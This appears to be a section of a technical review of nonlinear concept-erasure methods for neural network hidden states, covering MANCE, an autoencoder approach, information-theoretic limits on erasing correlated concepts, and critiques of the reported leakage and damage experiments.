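Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from a different idea about what makes an edit safe. They assume that natural hidden states lie near a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that edits which stay near it will preserve other concepts better. MANCE works in 60 rounds:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the current states, and retrain it from scratch every eight rounds.
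2. For each state, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited states and the main directions in which they differ from one another.
3. Calculate the gradient of the network's prediction, which is the direction that changes it fastest. Keep only the part along the neighbours' main directions, and give more weight to those in which they vary most.
4. Scale the result to length 1, call it *u*, and move the state: h′ = h − λ(u·h)u. Choose λ so that the state moves at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

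A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE, then removes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most, because a non-linear classifier can still separate classes with equal averages.

MANCE and COAST can move the same coordinate in opposite directions. Suppose two coordinates have a mean of zero, the same variance and a correlation of 0.9, so natural states lie close to the diagonal, and a researcher wants to lower the first coordinate by 1. If the edit's length is not fixed, COAST's penalty is lowest for the change (−1, 0.9), because raising the second coordinate cancels most of the movement along the diagonal. If MANCE keeps only the neighbours' main direction of variation, its change is proportional to (−1, −1), because the two coordinates usually fall together. With each variance set to 1, COAST's penalty is 0.19 for the first change and 3.8 for the second.

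If the second coordinate encodes some other concept, both edits change it, whereas lowering the first coordinate alone would not. So staying near the manifold doesn't guarantee locality. It may still help if later layers respond unpredictably to states unlike those they normally receive. Only comparing the model's outputs could show which matters more.

### Leakage under a damage budget

A method can nearly always reduce leakage by doing more damage, so Avitan and colleagues compare erasers under the same limit on damage. They train a new non-linear probe, as Elazar and Goldberg did, and measure leakage as its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. They measure damage by the drop in a probe's accuracy on a *control concept* that the edit should preserve. For each method, they report the round with the least leakage among those that keep this drop within the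 limit, such as one percentage point.

The text experiments covered 13 language models and three concepts, giving 39 settings. The researchers erased gender from short biographies (with profession as the control), the safety of responses (helpfulness), and sycophancy (answer preference). In the table, a setting counts as "at chance" if leakage is within half a point of zero, and the average leakage covers only settings within the budget.

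| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | Settings at chance, of those within budget | Leakage, 5-point budget | Settings at chance, of those within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold limit | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |

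IGBP repeatedly trains a non-linear probe and moves the states to its decision boundary. The counts reported for Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, are inconsistent, because another comparison in the same paper puts only 13 of its 39 settings within the one-point budget. LEACE and INLP remove only linear information, so their high leakage to a non-linear probe is unsurprising. Applying MANCE after LEACE cut the average leakage at the one-point budget from 19.1 to 1.5 points.

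Gender was the hardest concept to erase without damage, because it correlates with profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models with a budget of one point, and in 12 with a budget of five points. Obliviator did so in none of them at either budget.

The choice of control concept matters just as much for images. Avitan and colleagues separately erased each of 40 face attributes from the representations of the image model CLIP. They ran the test once with the five attributes least correlated with the target as controls, and once with the five most correlated. When the target is "male", for instance, the first set includes blurriness and the second includes wearing lipstick. MANCE++ stayed within the one-point budget for 39 of the 40 attributes with the weakly correlated controls, but for 19 with the strongly correlated ones.

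### How firm the near-zero leakage is

Avitan and colleagues fitted the erasers on training data and measured both scores on separate test data, but they also used the test scores to choose which round to report. In the text settings the test set has 2,400 examples, so a probe's accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the true leakage stays between one and two points for many rounds, at least one round may well score close to zero by chance. This favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which produces only one result. Choosing the round on the validation data the researchers had already set aside would remove this bias.

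A stronger attacker might also find more leakage. The probe that measured leakage was weaker than the network that MANCE used to guide the erasure. The probe had 128 hidden units and trained for up to 200 steps, while the network had 512 units and trained for 800 steps. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores hold for a fixed type of probe and are not a guarantee. They also note that the damage score covers only the control concepts they chose.

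The last row of the table is their evidence that the manifold limit caused the improvement. However, that version also drops the cap on how far each state can move, and uses a λ of 29.31 everywhere. This is the average λ in MANCE++, but applying the average to every state can move some of them much farther than the cap allows. Suppose two states have components of 0.01 and 1 along *u*, and the cap lets each move by 0.5. MANCE would use a λ of 50 for the first and 0.5 for the second, an average of about 25. Using 25 for both in the same formula would move the second state by 25, or 50 times the cap. If the unconstrained version works this way, its poor results may come from oversized steps. A better comparison would drop the manifold limit but keep the cap.

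### Keeping everything except the concept

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes an autoencoder with two parts. An encoder turns each hidden state *x* into a code *z*, and a decoder rebuilds *x* from *z* and the concept's label *c*. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding x) + λ·(statistical dependence between z and c)

Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain the concept. The first term discourages the encoder from dropping anything else. If *z* is independent of *c*, the information that the code keeps about the hidden state is

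I(X; Z) = H(X given C) − H(X given Z, C)

where H measures uncertainty. Perfect rebuilding makes the last term zero, so no other code that is independent of the concept can keep more.

The full guarantee also requires that every hidden state come from two independent sources, the concept C and everything else, U. In real text, C and U are rarely independent. For example, if C is gender and most nurses in a set of biographies are women, then profession belongs to U but also reveals gender.

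On BERT's representations of such biographies, the method reduced a probe's accuracy for gender to about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy was about 74%, clearly better than the 61% for the better version of Obliviator at a similar level of leakage, but still six or seven points below the 80.5% for unedited representations.

### Breaking the assumption on purpose

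To find out what happens when U and C are dependent, the researchers generated artificial data. U consisted of three independent, normally distributed numbers, U₀, U₁ and U₂. The concept had four classes, which depended on a score:

s = ρU₀ + √(1 − ρ²)·ε

Here ε is random noise, and the class is the quartile in which *s* falls. The concept is independent of U at ρ = 0 and completely determined by U₀ at ρ = 1. U₁ and U₂ are independent of the concept at every ρ. A fixed function mapped U and C to 16-dimensional hidden states.

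A new probe's accuracy for the concept stayed near the chance level of 25% at every value of ρ. U₁ and U₂ could still be recovered almost perfectly from the code. U₀ became harder to recover as ρ rose, gradually at first. The researchers report that most of it survived up to about ρ = 0.5.

They also tested steering, by decoding each code with a different label. Since they had written the function that generated the data, they could compare the result with the correct hidden state. The squared error rose from 0.011 at ρ = 0 to 0.206 at ρ = 1, though doing nothing would have given an error of about 1.5. A classifier, the usual measure of success, assigned the new label to 100% of the steered states at every ρ, so it did not detect the nearly twentyfold increase in error.

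### When the wanted feature reveals the concept

The loss of U₀ is not a fault of this particular autoencoder. Suppose a code Z contains no information about the concept, so I(Z; C) = 0. The information that Z has about U and C together can be split in two ways:

I(Z; U) + I(Z; C given U) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; U given C)

The first term on the right is zero and no term can be negative, so I(Z; U) is at most I(Z; U given C). This in turn cannot exceed the uncertainty about U that remains once C is known. Therefore

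I(Z; U) ≤ H(U) − I(U; C)

A method that removes all information about the concept from the code must also remove at least as much information about the wanted feature as that feature carries about the concept. It can therefore keep all the information about the feature only if the feature and the concept are independent.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of women and men, 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. If the code contains no information about gender, any classifier using it must predict "nurse" at the same rate for both groups. At a rate of 50%, it misclassifies at least 40% of each group. At 90%, it can classify every woman correctly but misclassifies at least 80% of the men. No rate gives an overall accuracy above 60%, even if the original states identified the profession perfectly.

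If the data is balanced so that each profession has equal numbers of women and men, a representation could keep profession and hide gender within that sample. But on the original population, an attacker could still guess gender from profession, and a researcher has to decide whether that counts as leakage. If the representation is supposed to keep profession, the natural baseline is how well profession alone predicts gender, rather than chance.

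The researchers used a similar baseline in an experiment on toxic text with Qwen2.5-7B. The topic of a prompt alone predicted whether it was toxic with 71.4% accuracy. New probes detected toxicity in 86.8% of cases before the edit and 77.1% after the autoencoder replaced the states. The second figure is 27 points above chance but less than 6 points above the topic baseline.

### Other attackers and the model itself

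For the biographies and tweets, the researchers used a larger probe than Avitan and colleagues did, trained it three times and reported the highest accuracy. They also tried other types of classifier. On the mention task from Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, where guessing gives 50.1%, a four-layer neural network recovered race with 52.9% accuracy. A simpler classifier, which looks up the most similar tweets, reached 57.3%, more than twice as far above guessing.

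A statistical test for any dependence between code and race gave a similar result. It detected none in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With samples of 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment; chance alone would produce about one detection in 20. The remaining leak is small enough that the test needed the larger samples to detect it. The main results may be slightly optimistic because the researchers reported the best of five training runs for each method.

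Probes on the code can't show whether the model still works with the edited states. When the researchers put the decoded states back into Qwen at every step, perplexity rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the states without changing the label did similar damage, so the cause was the error in rebuilding and not the steering. They therefore kept the original state and added only the difference between two decoded versions:

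h′ = h + β[D(z, c′) − D(z, c)]

D is the decoder, *c* is the toxic label, *c′* is the non-toxic label, and β sets the edit's strength. Most of the reconstruction error cancels in the subtraction. The researchers compared this edit with others at strengths that kept the text about equally close to the prompt's topic. At β = 1, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. Turner and colleagues' Activation Addition reached 0.076 with a perplexity of 4.03, and a simple shift between the class averages reached 0.095 with a perplexity of 3.74.
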